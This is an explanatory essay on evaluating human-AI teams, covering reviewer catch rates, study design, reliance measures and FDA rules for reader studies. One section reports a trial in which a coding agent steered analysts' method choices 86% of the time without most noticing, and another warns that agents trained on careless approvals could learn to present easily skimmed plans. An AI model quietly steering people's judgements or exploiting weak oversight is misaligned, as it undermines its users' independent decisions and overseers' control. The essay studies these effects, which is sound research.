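If an AI is more accurate alone than with a human reviewer, the reviewer must introduce more errors than she removes. An organisation that let the AI decide would make fewer mistakes, work faster and save her salary. This argument gets stronger as AI improves, because a more accurate model leaves the reviewer fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to change wrongly. AI is also now better than people at many more tasks than in mid-2023, when the pooled studies end, so teams in new experiments might well fall further behind AI alone.

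In a recent example from medicine, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

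But the researchers compared MAI-DxO only with individual physicians and reported no results for physicians working with it. According to Fortune (2025), physicians in an earlier version of the study were not allowed to use generative AI. The results show that the system diagnoses these cases much better than physicians do, but not that a physician who reviewed its diagnoses would make them worse. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft's planned hospital study will compare the system with physicians' independent evaluations, so it may not answer this question either.

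As a rough calculation, suppose the physician could correct 36% of the system's wrong diagnoses, the same share of cases that physicians solved overall. The team would then score about 89% if she left every right diagnosis alone, but overturning just over 7% of the right diagnoses would cancel out the whole gain. Dell'Acqua's recruiters rejected about 15% of the recommendations of an AI that was almost always right. The cases that the system gets wrong are probably also harder than average for physicians, which would leave her even less room for mistakes.

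Some defenders of human review reply that experiments underestimate what a reviewer contributes. Others say that accuracy isn't the only reason to have one.

### Information that the AI lacks

A doctor may notice that a patient looks ill, or a judge may have read a police report that a risk score doesn't account for. This private information can make a reviewer useful even if she is less accurate than the AI overall.

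This is a good objection to experiments that withhold information reviewers would normally have. It is weaker when the reviewers had that information and the AI alone still did better, because the team's result already reflects how they used it. The evidence on how much private information adds is mixed. In Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment, clinical histories improved radiologists' estimates slightly, if at all. In Dane County, the score alone was not clearly better than the judge, who had more information.

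People can also contribute without private information, because they and AI make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than those from either group alone.

But the combined diagnoses didn't depend on a doctor deciding whether to believe the AI. Berger and colleagues note that complementarity is well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically, but much less so when people see the AI's output before deciding. The evidence that doctors and AI make different errors is therefore a better argument for asking a doctor's opinion than for letting her overrule the AI. A hospital could record her diagnosis before she sees the AI's and use a formula to combine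 the two.

### Rare errors that do great harm

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in radiology and bail decisions, a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents rare disasters. Suppose an AI makes one catastrophic error in 1,000 cases. The reviewer has a 50% chance of catching it, but she also introduces ten ordinary errors. She lowers the team's accuracy by almost a percentage point, but she is still worth having if the catastrophic error is more than 20 times as bad as an ordinary one.

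The meta-analysis can't test this argument. It compared average performance, and most of the experiments were too short for rare errors to appear. If each participant judges 30 cases, only about 3% of participants will see an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

Reviewers would probably catch more of these errors when the output is easy to check. When the AI missed a cancer, the Nottingham radiologists found it less often than they did without the AI. The Los Angeles students, who could open the relevant pages, noticed almost every claim for too much money. An organisation that keeps reviewers to prevent disasters therefore needs evidence that they catch the errors it fears.

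### When conditions change

An AI that has been more accurate than its reviewers may lose that advantage after a software update, or when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different kinds of patients. The reviewer might then limit the damage.

Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial partly supports this reply. Participants corrected more than half of the failing AI's errors, but few mentioned unprompted that it had become less reliable, so their reports would have been a poor way to detect the decline.

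Regular tests on local cases, which the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends, could detect many faults without a reviewer on every case. But they cover only the conditions that the test cases represent, and they don't protect patients treated between the start of a fault and the next test.

Reviewers may become less able to handle a failure the longer they work with an AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as machines take over more of a job, operators get less practice at it and lose track of what is happening, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

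### Redesigning tools for the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask users to approve some of their actions. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because users approve so many requests that they stop reading them, and because they lose the skills needed to spot a mistake.

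An advocate of automation could take this as another reason to remove the reviewer, but Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to support her instead. They argue that someone has to judge what an agent does while it works, because agents can do costly or irreversible things and no one can test every sequence of actions in advance.

They propose that an agent stop before a consequential step and offer alternatives, or group related changes for the user to review together. Users might record their own view before seeing the agent's. Employers would give reviewers breaks, have them regularly do the work without AI and make sure they don't benefit from approving its output. Employers could also check whether people spend steadily less time on each review while approving as much as before, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

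The paper is a position paper with no new experiments. It relies on earlier research on automation and human-computer interaction, studies of how people use generative AI, and developers' accounts of how hard it is to pay attention. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. This evidence makes it plausible that overseeing agents weakens people's judgement, but it doesn't show that reviewers catch fewer errors after months of such work.

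Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach agents to present plans that are easy to skim.

The evidence for their remedies is mixed too. Having people think before seeing the AI's answer helped them catch errors in the experiment with pictures of meals but not in the heart-sound trial. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike such designs. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that judging a search result is much easier than following a long plan as an agent carries it out. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that people can learn to use an AI better, but most of these results come from single sessions and provide little evidence of how people would oversee an AI over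 months.

Better software may not be enough. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a real oversight task for three months and discuss the features of the work that interface design can and can't support. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' view that employers have to change the job as well as the tools.

The case for redesigning the team is strongest for agents with open-ended tasks, because no one can measure in advance how well they would do alone in every situation. For a narrow task such as checking debt claims, an evaluator can measure how well the AI does alone, and if a redesigned team still does worse than that, the argument for automation remains.

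### Accountability and legal duties

People may also want a person to be accountable for decisions about their health or freedom. This reason for keeping a reviewer doesn't depend on accuracy, so a low team score isn't evidence against it.

But a reviewer can only take real responsibility for an output if she has the time, information and skill to judge it. Otherwise she mainly gives the organisation someone to blame. Mitchell and colleagues object that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, although developers and employers control users' working conditions. An organisation could make a named manager responsible for the whole system and let people appeal to a human, without having someone review every output. Accountability is therefore a stronger argument for naming a responsible person than for having a reviewer check each case.

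A legal duty can settle whether an organisation may remove the reviewer. The EU AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If the AI can't lawfully decide alone, the practical choice is between models, interfaces and ways of training reviewers.

Testing the AI alone is still worthwhile in such cases because it shows how much the duty raises or lowers accuracy. A legislator deciding whether to keep the duty needs that figure, since the duty's existence in law doesn't justify keeping it.

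## How to design a team evaluation

The result of a team evaluation depends on choices the evaluator makes before anyone reads a case.

### Arms and participants

The arms a study needs depend on the decision it will inform. An employer deciding whether to adopt an AI compares the team with people working alone. If it is deciding whether to remove the reviewer, it compares the team with the AI alone. To choose between two models, it needs a team arm for each, with reviewers assigned to the arms at random. The AI-alone arm adds little work to any of these studies, because nobody has to review the cases again once they have labels.

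The choice of success measure can matter as much as the choice of trial arms. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's trial of its own AI agent for sorting emails that users have flagged as suspicious. Analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many real phishing emails per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The agent also put the emails in order of priority. Analysts who see more phishing emails per minute will identify more of them even if they judge each one no better, so the first figure probably reflects the order of work as well as the analysts' judgment.

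Participants should resemble the people who will do the job, both in expertise and in how they use AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a company's data-science hiring test and thought aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output but completed less, so scoring participants by how much they completed would have favoured those who checked least.

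### Whose answer comes first

If a reviewer records her own answer before she sees the AI's, the evaluator can tell whether a wrong final decision was her own mistake or one she took from the AI. But answering first can change how she uses the AI, as it seems to have done for the people who judged pictures of meals. Many workplaces also don't require reviewers to answer first.

To avoid this, the evaluator can have each reviewer read the same cases twice, weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. Half of the reviewers should start with the AI, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. The Nottingham radiologists all started without it, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from the effect of the order. Another option is to assign some reviewers to answer before seeing the AI's output and others to see it immediately, as the ChatBench and heart-sound researchers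 did. The evaluator can then measure team accuracy in the group whose procedure matches the real workplace, and use the other group to study how people change their minds.

### What counts as the right answer

The right answer sometimes comes from a later event, such as a biopsy or a missed loan payment, or from a document, as in the Los Angeles debt cases. Otherwise the evaluator needs a panel of experts, who shouldn't see the AI's output because seeing it might make them more likely to agree with it. The choice of panel can change the conclusion, as it did when Agarwal and colleagues ranked the chest X-ray AI against radiologists.

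When correct answers are slow or expensive to obtain, Lee suggests labelling a sample of cases or tracking substitute measures, such as how often people disagree with the AI. But disagreement is a poor substitute for the catch rate, because it rises both when a reviewer corrects more errors and when she overturns more correct outputs.

### How many AI errors a study needs

Reviewers can catch errors only when the AI makes them, so the number of AI errors limits how precisely a study can measure the catch rate. With *n* errors and a catch rate *c*, the 95% margin of error is about

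**1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n)**

The margin is widest when *c* is 0.5. A ten-point margin then requires an *n* of 1.96² × 0.25/0.1², or about 96 errors. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time makes 96 errors in about 1,900 cases. A five-point margin requires four times as many cases.

This calculation treats the errors as independent, but some reviewers are more careful than others and will catch more of them. Twelve answers from one person therefore provide less information about reviewers in general than one answer from each of 12 people. The standard correction is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of errors each reviewer faces and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same reviewer. If each reviewer faces 12 errors and ρ is 0.1, the study needs 2.1 times as many errors, or about 200 spread over 17 reviewers.

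| AI's error rate | Cases if every answer is independent | Cases with 12 errors per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 20,000 |

When ρ is 0.1, a single reviewer can never provide more information than ten independent errors would, however many cases she reviews. Recruiting more reviewers therefore helps more than giving each one more cases. The errors also need to vary, for the same reason. If every reviewer sees the same 12 wrong outputs and those happen to be easy to spot, adding a hundred reviewers won't correct the estimate.

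Comparing two models takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 45% and 55%, an evaluator needs about 390 errors from each model, even if every answer is independent. A model with a 5% error rate would have to answer 7,800 cases to produce that many errors, compared with 3,900 for a model with a 10% error rate. In the earlier example of a weaker model that made a better team, the two teams' scores were 0.65 points apart. Detecting that gap would take about 18,000 decisions from each team, or fewer if both teams read the same cases. The amount of data required may help explain why so few studies have tested whether a better model can make a worse team.

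### Planted errors and rare targets

An evaluator can do without most of these cases by planting errors, as the medical researchers did. If 30% of outputs are wrong, as in Dratsch and colleagues' main set of mammograms, 320 readings include 96 errors. She then puts the measured *k* and *c* and the AI's real accuracy into the formula for team accuracy.

This works only if reviewers behave the same way when errors are rare, and research on visual search suggests they may not. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in cluttered images. Participants missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report something.

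The same thing happens to professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. An AI's errors are also rare, so experiments with many planted errors may overstate how many a reviewer would catch in practice. But these studies didn't involve AI advice, so we can't tell from them by how much.

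Frequent errors can also make people trust an AI less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants therefore reacted only weakly to the errors: their bids fell by 6 cents between one failure and five, while the AI's value to them would have fallen by 20 cents if it succeeded as often for them as in the demonstration. Bids measure willingness to use an AI rather than skill at catching its mistakes, but a reviewer who trusts an AI less may well check its work more.

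The bids did not differ significantly depending on whether the AI had failed on simple or complicated diagrams. The type of diagram could still have a large effect on a catch rate, because people notice some errors much more easily than others. Planted errors should therefore resemble the AI's real ones.

A safer design follows Evans and colleagues by planting a few errors in ordinary work over several months, with software that reverses each one before it affects anybody. If 2% of cases contain a planted error, planting 96 errors would take 4,800 cases. If that is too slow, the evaluator can give some reviewers an AI that is wrong 5% of the time and others one that is wrong 25% of the time. If the first group catches a smaller share of errors, the second group's results are too optimistic for an AI that rarely fails.

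### Length of use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, so they mainly measured people who were still getting to know the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham's radiologists rejected far fewer of their AI's findings by the second year than at first, so an evaluation that ended after a month would not have described how the team worked a year later. Repeating the measurement after a few weeks and again after several months would show such a change, provided the developer doesn't update the model in between.

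### Two ways to lose accuracy

The evaluator also needs to know why a team falls short. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the shortfall into two losses. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the other from following it in the wrong cases.

A reviewer's reliance level can be defined as how often she follows the AI when its answer differs from her own first answer. This measure excludes cases where the two agree, because there is no way to tell which answer she followed. The evaluation then compares her with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and always chooses whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right.

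In a hypothetical test, a reviewer and an AI each classify the same 100 images as normal or abnormal. They agree on 60 and are right about 54 of those. Of the 40 they disagree on, 20 are sharp and 20 are blurred. The AI is right about 18 of the sharp images but only 6 of the blurred ones. In each group of 20, the reviewer follows the AI on 15 images but can't tell when it is right.

| | Disagreements decided the AI's way | Images right |
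|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 0 | 70 |
| AI alone | 40 | 78 |
| Actual team | 15 sharp, 15 blurred | 76 |
| Best possible with 30 | 20 sharp, 10 blurred | 82 |
| Rational decision-maker | 20 sharp | 86 |

The team scores ten points below the rational decision-maker. Four of those points are the reliance loss (86 − 82), because the reviewer follows the AI on 30 disagreements when 20 would be best. The other six are the discrimination loss (82 − 76), because she follows it on too many blurred images and too few sharp ones. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the two answers could add to the better one alone, which is eight points here (86 − 78). This gives losses of 0.5 and 0.75, which add up to more than 1 because the team did worse than the AI alone.

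An employer who knows only that the reviewer relies on the AI too much could make things worse. If the employer persuaded her to follow the AI on half of the disagreements instead of three-quarters, but she still couldn't tell which half to follow it on, she would get 74 images right instead of 76. Teaching her that the AI is less accurate on blurred images could gain six points without changing how often she follows it.

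The example also resolves a puzzle that Guo and colleagues describe. When a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, people seem to trust the AI too little, yet researchers who count individual mistakes often find that most come from accepting wrong outputs. Both are true of this reviewer, who would have scored two points more by always following the AI but accepted a wrong output in 12 of the 18 disagreements she got wrong.

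Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments and report finding losses that the original interpretations hadn't accounted for. The method requires the reviewer's own first answer and an estimate of what a rational decision-maker could work out from each case. That estimate is difficult to make when cases differ in more ways than being sharp or blurred.

### Lee's four groups of measures

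Lee's March 2026 framework covers more of what an evaluator might record. Most of its measures come from a log of the reviewer's first answer, the AI's output, the final decision, the correct answer, the reviewer's confidence and the time of each step.

| Group | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happened? | The team's gain over the person and over the AI |
| Reliance and interaction | How did people use the AI? | Share of wrong outputs accepted, time taken to confirm or override |
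| Safety and harm | What went wrong? | Right first answers that became wrong, high-risk errors narrowly avoided, cases that should have gone to a supervisor but didn't |
| Learning and readiness | What changed over time? | Gap between confidence and accuracy, whether skills last and carry over to new tasks or models |

One useful measure is the reliance slope, which is the share of right outputs the reviewer accepts minus the share of wrong ones. A reviewer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones has a slope of zero. In the blurred-image example, the reviewer accepted 72 of 78 right outputs and 18 of 22 wrong ones, which gives a slope of about ten points.

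Another measure, which Lee calls regret, counts the cases where the team was wrong although the reviewer's first answer or the AI's was right. The blurred-image team had 18 such cases. Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker would still have had eight, because knowing whether an image is blurred only partly indicates who is right. Lee therefore treats the score a team would get with no regret as an upper limit rather than a target.

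Some of Lee's measures need careful interpretation. Lee uses the same formula for harm caused by the AI as for switching from a right answer to a wrong one, which is listed under reliance. People also change their minds on a second look, so an evaluator can attribute harm to the AI only after subtracting the switches people make without it. Lee measures retention as the change in a score between sessions, so a reviewer who is equally careless every time would appear to retain her skills perfectly. Lee offers the framework as a starting point and reports no new experiment with it.

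### Decisions with no agreed right answer

All of these measures require a right answer, but many professional decisions have several defensible ones. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026 by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin at Anthropic, describes a trial that measured an AI's influence on such decisions. The researchers asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

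Each analyst had to make four choices about the method and then recommend expanding or ending the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, which included measuring productivity as yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and giving each farm equal weight or giving more weight to those that produced more. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

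For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip or the instructions. If the agent had had no influence, they would have chosen its option half the time. On the four decisions about method, they chose it 86% of the time.

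Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the agent's preference caused the choices. In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts who already had a view changed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an unplanned analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

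When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An employer therefore can't judge an AI's influence from analysts' written reasons. The analysts who didn't mention the agent may still have known it influenced them, since someone explaining why she measured yield per hectare may give the argument she finds convincing without saying where she heard it.

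The trial can't show that following the agent made the analysis worse, because both options were defensible. It also can't show that an AI is more persuasive than a colleague. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion, which also happens in meetings without AI. The agent spoke first in 77% of the decisions, often before the analyst seems to have formed an opinion. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and they worked on only one task, with invented data. The researchers registered their plan after 17 participants had started.

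The agent also had instructions to take a side, unlike an ordinary agent. But when the researchers ran it without those instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use the same agent, their conclusions may therefore agree because the agent tends to make the same choices for each of them, and a reader could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, with median times of 90 and 65 minutes respectively. This is weak evidence that the agent helps, because only 11 people worked without AI. They had also chosen to do so, and may have differed from the others in skill.

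### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed in 2025 that team evaluations become a normal way to test AI. *UpBench* (2025) summarises their position paper as a call to move from testing AI alone to "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. The name comes from chess, where a centaur is a person playing with a computer's help. Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest recruiting crowdworkers, running randomised trials that change one component of the team at a time, and keeping permanent leaderboards on which teams compete.

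One economic argument for evaluating teams is that developers try to raise benchmark scores, so benchmarks that compare AI with people encourage them to build replacements for people. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) makes a similar case and describes a possible first test. Programmers would fix real problems in open-source software alone, with an AI in real time, or by exchanging work with it, and the AI would also work alone. The programmers would take a test without AI before and after, to show whether using it had improved their skills.

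Cost is the most obvious objection. If each review takes four minutes, as in the Los Angeles court, and reviewers earn the $40 an hour that Dell'Acqua paid recruiters, the 4,000 reviews needed at a 5% error rate would cost about $11,000, and the reviews needed at a 1% error rate about $54,000. Radiologists paid $10 a reading would cost about $40,000 and $200,000. A hospital system could afford that before buying an AI, but a developer couldn't repeat it for every version of a model. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* therefore recommends testing most versions alone or with simulated users, and keeping real participants mainly for systems close to release.

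Such studies are also slow, and developers may replace the model before the results appear. An evaluator can make her results useful for longer by measuring how people respond to advice, in addition to one team's score. Agarwal and colleagues' curve, for example, can forecast a team's accuracy with a newer AI. A permanent panel of reviewers would speed up each new study, but its members would become more practised than ordinary users and would need fresh cases each time.

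It is harder to know whether results carry over from one group of users to another. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists and fact-checkers, for example, made different mistakes and would have needed different training. Crowdworkers cost less but are poor substitutes for radiologists or judges. Regulators face the same question when they decide which doctors to include in reader studies of medical devices.

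### Simulated users

Simulating users with a language model would remove much of the cost and delay of testing with people. But even after training on real conversations, ChatBench's simulated users were only slightly better than Llama's solo accuracy at predicting how well real users did with Llama. A simulator is worth using only if it predicts the team's results better than the model's accuracy alone does.

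Predicting which questions people get right is easier than predicting which of two models makes the better team. To test a simulator on the harder task, an evaluator could take several pairs of models that real people have already used and check whether results from simulated users put each pair in the same order. The pairs should include at least one where the less accurate model made the better team, such as Mahmood and colleagues' two image classifiers. Otherwise, a simulator that always ranks the more accurate model higher would look reliable.

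*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* warns that simulated users probably show too little of people's biases, tiredness and variety, and shouldn't replace real participants. These traits affect how many errors a reviewer catches late in a long shift. A programmer could make a simulated reviewer less careful after 500 correct outputs in a row, but she would need data from real reviewers to know how much less.

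## Medical device regulators and the performance of the human-AI team

Companies usually have to submit test results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell diagnostic software in the United States. For software that helps doctors read images, the main test is typically a reader study, in which doctors read the same images with and without the software. Medical regulators have therefore been assessing human-AI teams for longer than most AI researchers have, and hospitals have used some of the products long enough for researchers to check how well they worked in practice.

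### Early software for mammograms

In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammography, R2 Technology's ImageChecker. After the radiologist read a mammogram, the software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist looked again before deciding. In an early study, Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) tested the software on 115 mammograms where radiologists had missed a cancer that a panel later considered suspicious enough to follow up. The software marked 89 of these, so the researchers estimated that it could reduce missed cancers by up to 77%.

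That estimate assumes radiologists act on every correct mark. The study checked that 14 radiologists didn't recall more women after their clinics installed the software, but it didn't measure how many more cancers they found.

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for computer-aided detection in 2002, and use of the software spread quickly. Two large studies then compared ordinary screening with and without it. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software to about 130,000 read without it.

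| | Fenton, before | Fenton, after | Lehman, without | Lehman, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities Fenton and colleagues studied that adopted the software, radiologists recalled about 30 more healthy women per 1,000 after adoption, and biopsies rose by a fifth. The changes in sensitivity and in cancers found could easily be due to chance. Lehman and colleagues found no improvement on any of the three measures. Among the 107 radiologists in their study who read both with and without the software, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

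Neither study randomised anyone, so differences between clinics or patients may have affected the results. Fenton and colleagues also studied film mammograms and radiologists who were new to the software, but Lehman and colleagues still found no benefit with digital mammograms from later years, when radiologists had more practice. The two studies are good evidence that a detector that looks useful can fail to improve radiologists' accuracy. They don't show the same of newer AI, which helped radiologists find more cancers in the Swedish MASAI trial.

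### How a reader study works

The full name of the standard design is a multi-reader multi-case study. It usually has five steps.

1. The company collects past scans for which a biopsy, later follow-up or an expert panel has established the right answer. It includes a much higher share of patients with the disease than a clinic would see, since otherwise it would need thousands of scans.
2. It recruits doctors who resemble the intended users.
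3. Each doctor reads every scan with the device and without it, usually several weeks apart. Half start with the device. In some studies, each doctor instead reads a scan alone and then immediately rereads it with the device's output.
4. The doctors rate how suspicious each scan looks. Researchers calculate each doctor's accuracy, often as an AUC, with and without the device, and average the differences.
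5. They check whether the average gain meets a standard they set in advance, allowing for chance.

The last step is harder than it looks, because both the doctors and the scans are samples. Another group of doctors might benefit less from the device, and another set of scans might suit it better. If researchers measure the gain as the change in the share of correct readings, its variance is

**variance = σ_R²/R + σ_C²/N + σ_RC²/(R·N)**

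Here *R* is the number of readers and *N* the number of cases. σ_R measures how much the gain differs between readers, σ_C how much it differs between cases, and σ_RC the remaining variation. Studies that use the AUC need more complex formulas that follow the same logic.

Suppose σ_R is 0.03, σ_C is 0.15 and σ_RC is 0.4. With ten readers and 200 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points. Doubling the number of cases reduces it to 2.7 points, but even an unlimited number would leave it at 1.9 points, because there would still be only ten readers. A company that ignored the differences between readers could happen to recruit ten receptive doctors and wrongly conclude that the device helps doctors in general.

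Even if the statistics are right, the gain may not appear in a clinic. Suppose a device puts two false marks on every mammogram and also marks 90% of cancers. In a study of 200 mammograms, half with cancer, about one mark in five is on a cancer. In a screening clinic where about four women in 1,000 have cancer, only about one mark in 560 is. Radiologists in the clinic soon learn that nearly all the marks are false, so they have less reason to look closely at each one than radiologists in the study.

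Companies can reply that doctors read the same artificial mix of scans with and without the device, so the effect of the mix cancels out. That is true if the mix affects both kinds of reading equally. But the mix also determines how often the device's marks are right, which affects only the readings in which doctors can see them.

Doctors in a study also know that their answers won't affect any patient, and they follow the study's instructions. If those instructions tell them to read each image before looking at the software's marks, the result may not apply to a busy clinic where radiologists look at the marks first.

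### The principle on the human-AI team

In October 2021, FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten principles for developing medical devices that use machine learning. The seventh principle in MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021) is headed "Focus is placed on the performance of the human-AI team". Where a model has a "human in the loop", developers should consider whether people can interpret its outputs and how well the team performs, "rather than just the performance of the model in isolation".

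The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which brings together regulators from many countries, published its own version in January 2025. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, called the two sets of principles "practically identical", but the seventh principle changed considerably. In IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), this principle covers the device's whole setting, including patients and caregivers as well as doctors, and lists what developers should consider, such as users' skill and expertise, the device's autonomy, "potential for overreliance" and foreseeable misuse.

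The 2025 version also weakens the warning about retraining. In 2021 the tenth principle warned that retraining a model could affect its safety and performance "as it is used by the human-AI team". The 2025 version keeps the warning but leaves out those words. Yet the team particularly needs attention when a model is retrained, because the updated model can make errors that users have not learned to expect, as Bansal and colleagues showed with Marvin.

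Neither document is binding. The regulators offered their 2021 principles as a foundation for good practice, and IMDRF describes its own as a "call to action" to standards bodies and regulators. A company could follow either one and still have to decide how many users to test, what to compare them with and what result is good enough. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, released in April 2026, gives more practical detail and links each principle to stages in a device's life.

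### What FDA asks companies to test

FDA applied the seventh principle to its own reviews in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft distinguishes standalone tests, which check whether the device's output was right, from team tests, which check whether the intended user does at least as well with the device as alone or with another device. FDA expects the balance between the two to depend on how much the device decides by itself, and says some devices may need both.

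As FDA words it, the team test checks at most for augmentation, meaning that doctors do better with the device than without it. It doesn't compare the team with the AI alone, so a device can pass even if doctors using it do worse than the device does by itself. A company that also ran the standalone test on the same cases could detect this by comparing the results.

The draft gives companies the option of comparing users of one device with users of another, which is the only comparison in it that could show a more accurate model making a worse team. However, when a company changes a model between testing and release, FDA asks only for a description of the differences and an assessment of how they might affect safety and effectiveness. A company might provide both without testing users again.

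FDA also recommends evaluating usability, meaning whether people can find, understand and apply the information a device gives them. Usability differs from team accuracy, because a radiologist may understand that a score of 10 means low suspicion and still be wrong to trust it. The draft acknowledges that users may be unable to check whether a complex model's recommendation is appropriate.

One of FDA's examples shows how a standalone score can mislead. Two skin-disease apps use the same diagnostic model, but one is stricter and rejects more photographs as low quality. Suppose that, out of 100 photographs, the stricter app rejects 20 and gets 76 of the other 80 right, for a score of 95%. The other app rejects five and gets 86 of 95 right, or about 91%. The stricter app scores higher, but it diagnoses ten fewer patients correctly and leaves more of the difficult ones to the doctor. FDA suggests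 counting rejected photographs as failures to see how much they affect the score, which here gives 76% and 86%.

The draft only makes recommendations, and companies may use other methods that meet the law. FDA has also been slow to finalize it. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finishing it as a lower-tier goal. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it became a top priority for the following year, so it was still a draft in October 2026.

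A stricter federal regulation covers medical image analyzers, which include software that points out possible breast cancers, lung nodules and tooth decay. It requires test results showing that the device improves readers' performance. Software that only moves urgent scans up a doctor's list comes under other rules, and companies can usually test it on its own.

The available counts suggest that most devices have reached the market without a published test of how well people perform with them. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. Companies had tested 126 only on past data, and for most devices they didn't compare clinicians' performance with and without the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (van Leeuwen et al., 2021) looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 radiology AI products on sale in Europe. It found none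 for 64, and only 18 had evidence of an effect beyond the software's accuracy, such as on doctors' diagnoses or patients' outcomes.

Both counts predate FDA's draft, and neither includes tests that companies kept private. Buyers may not learn much more from future summaries, because FDA's suggested format for describing a device to the public has an entry for accuracy but no separate entry for users' accuracy with the device.

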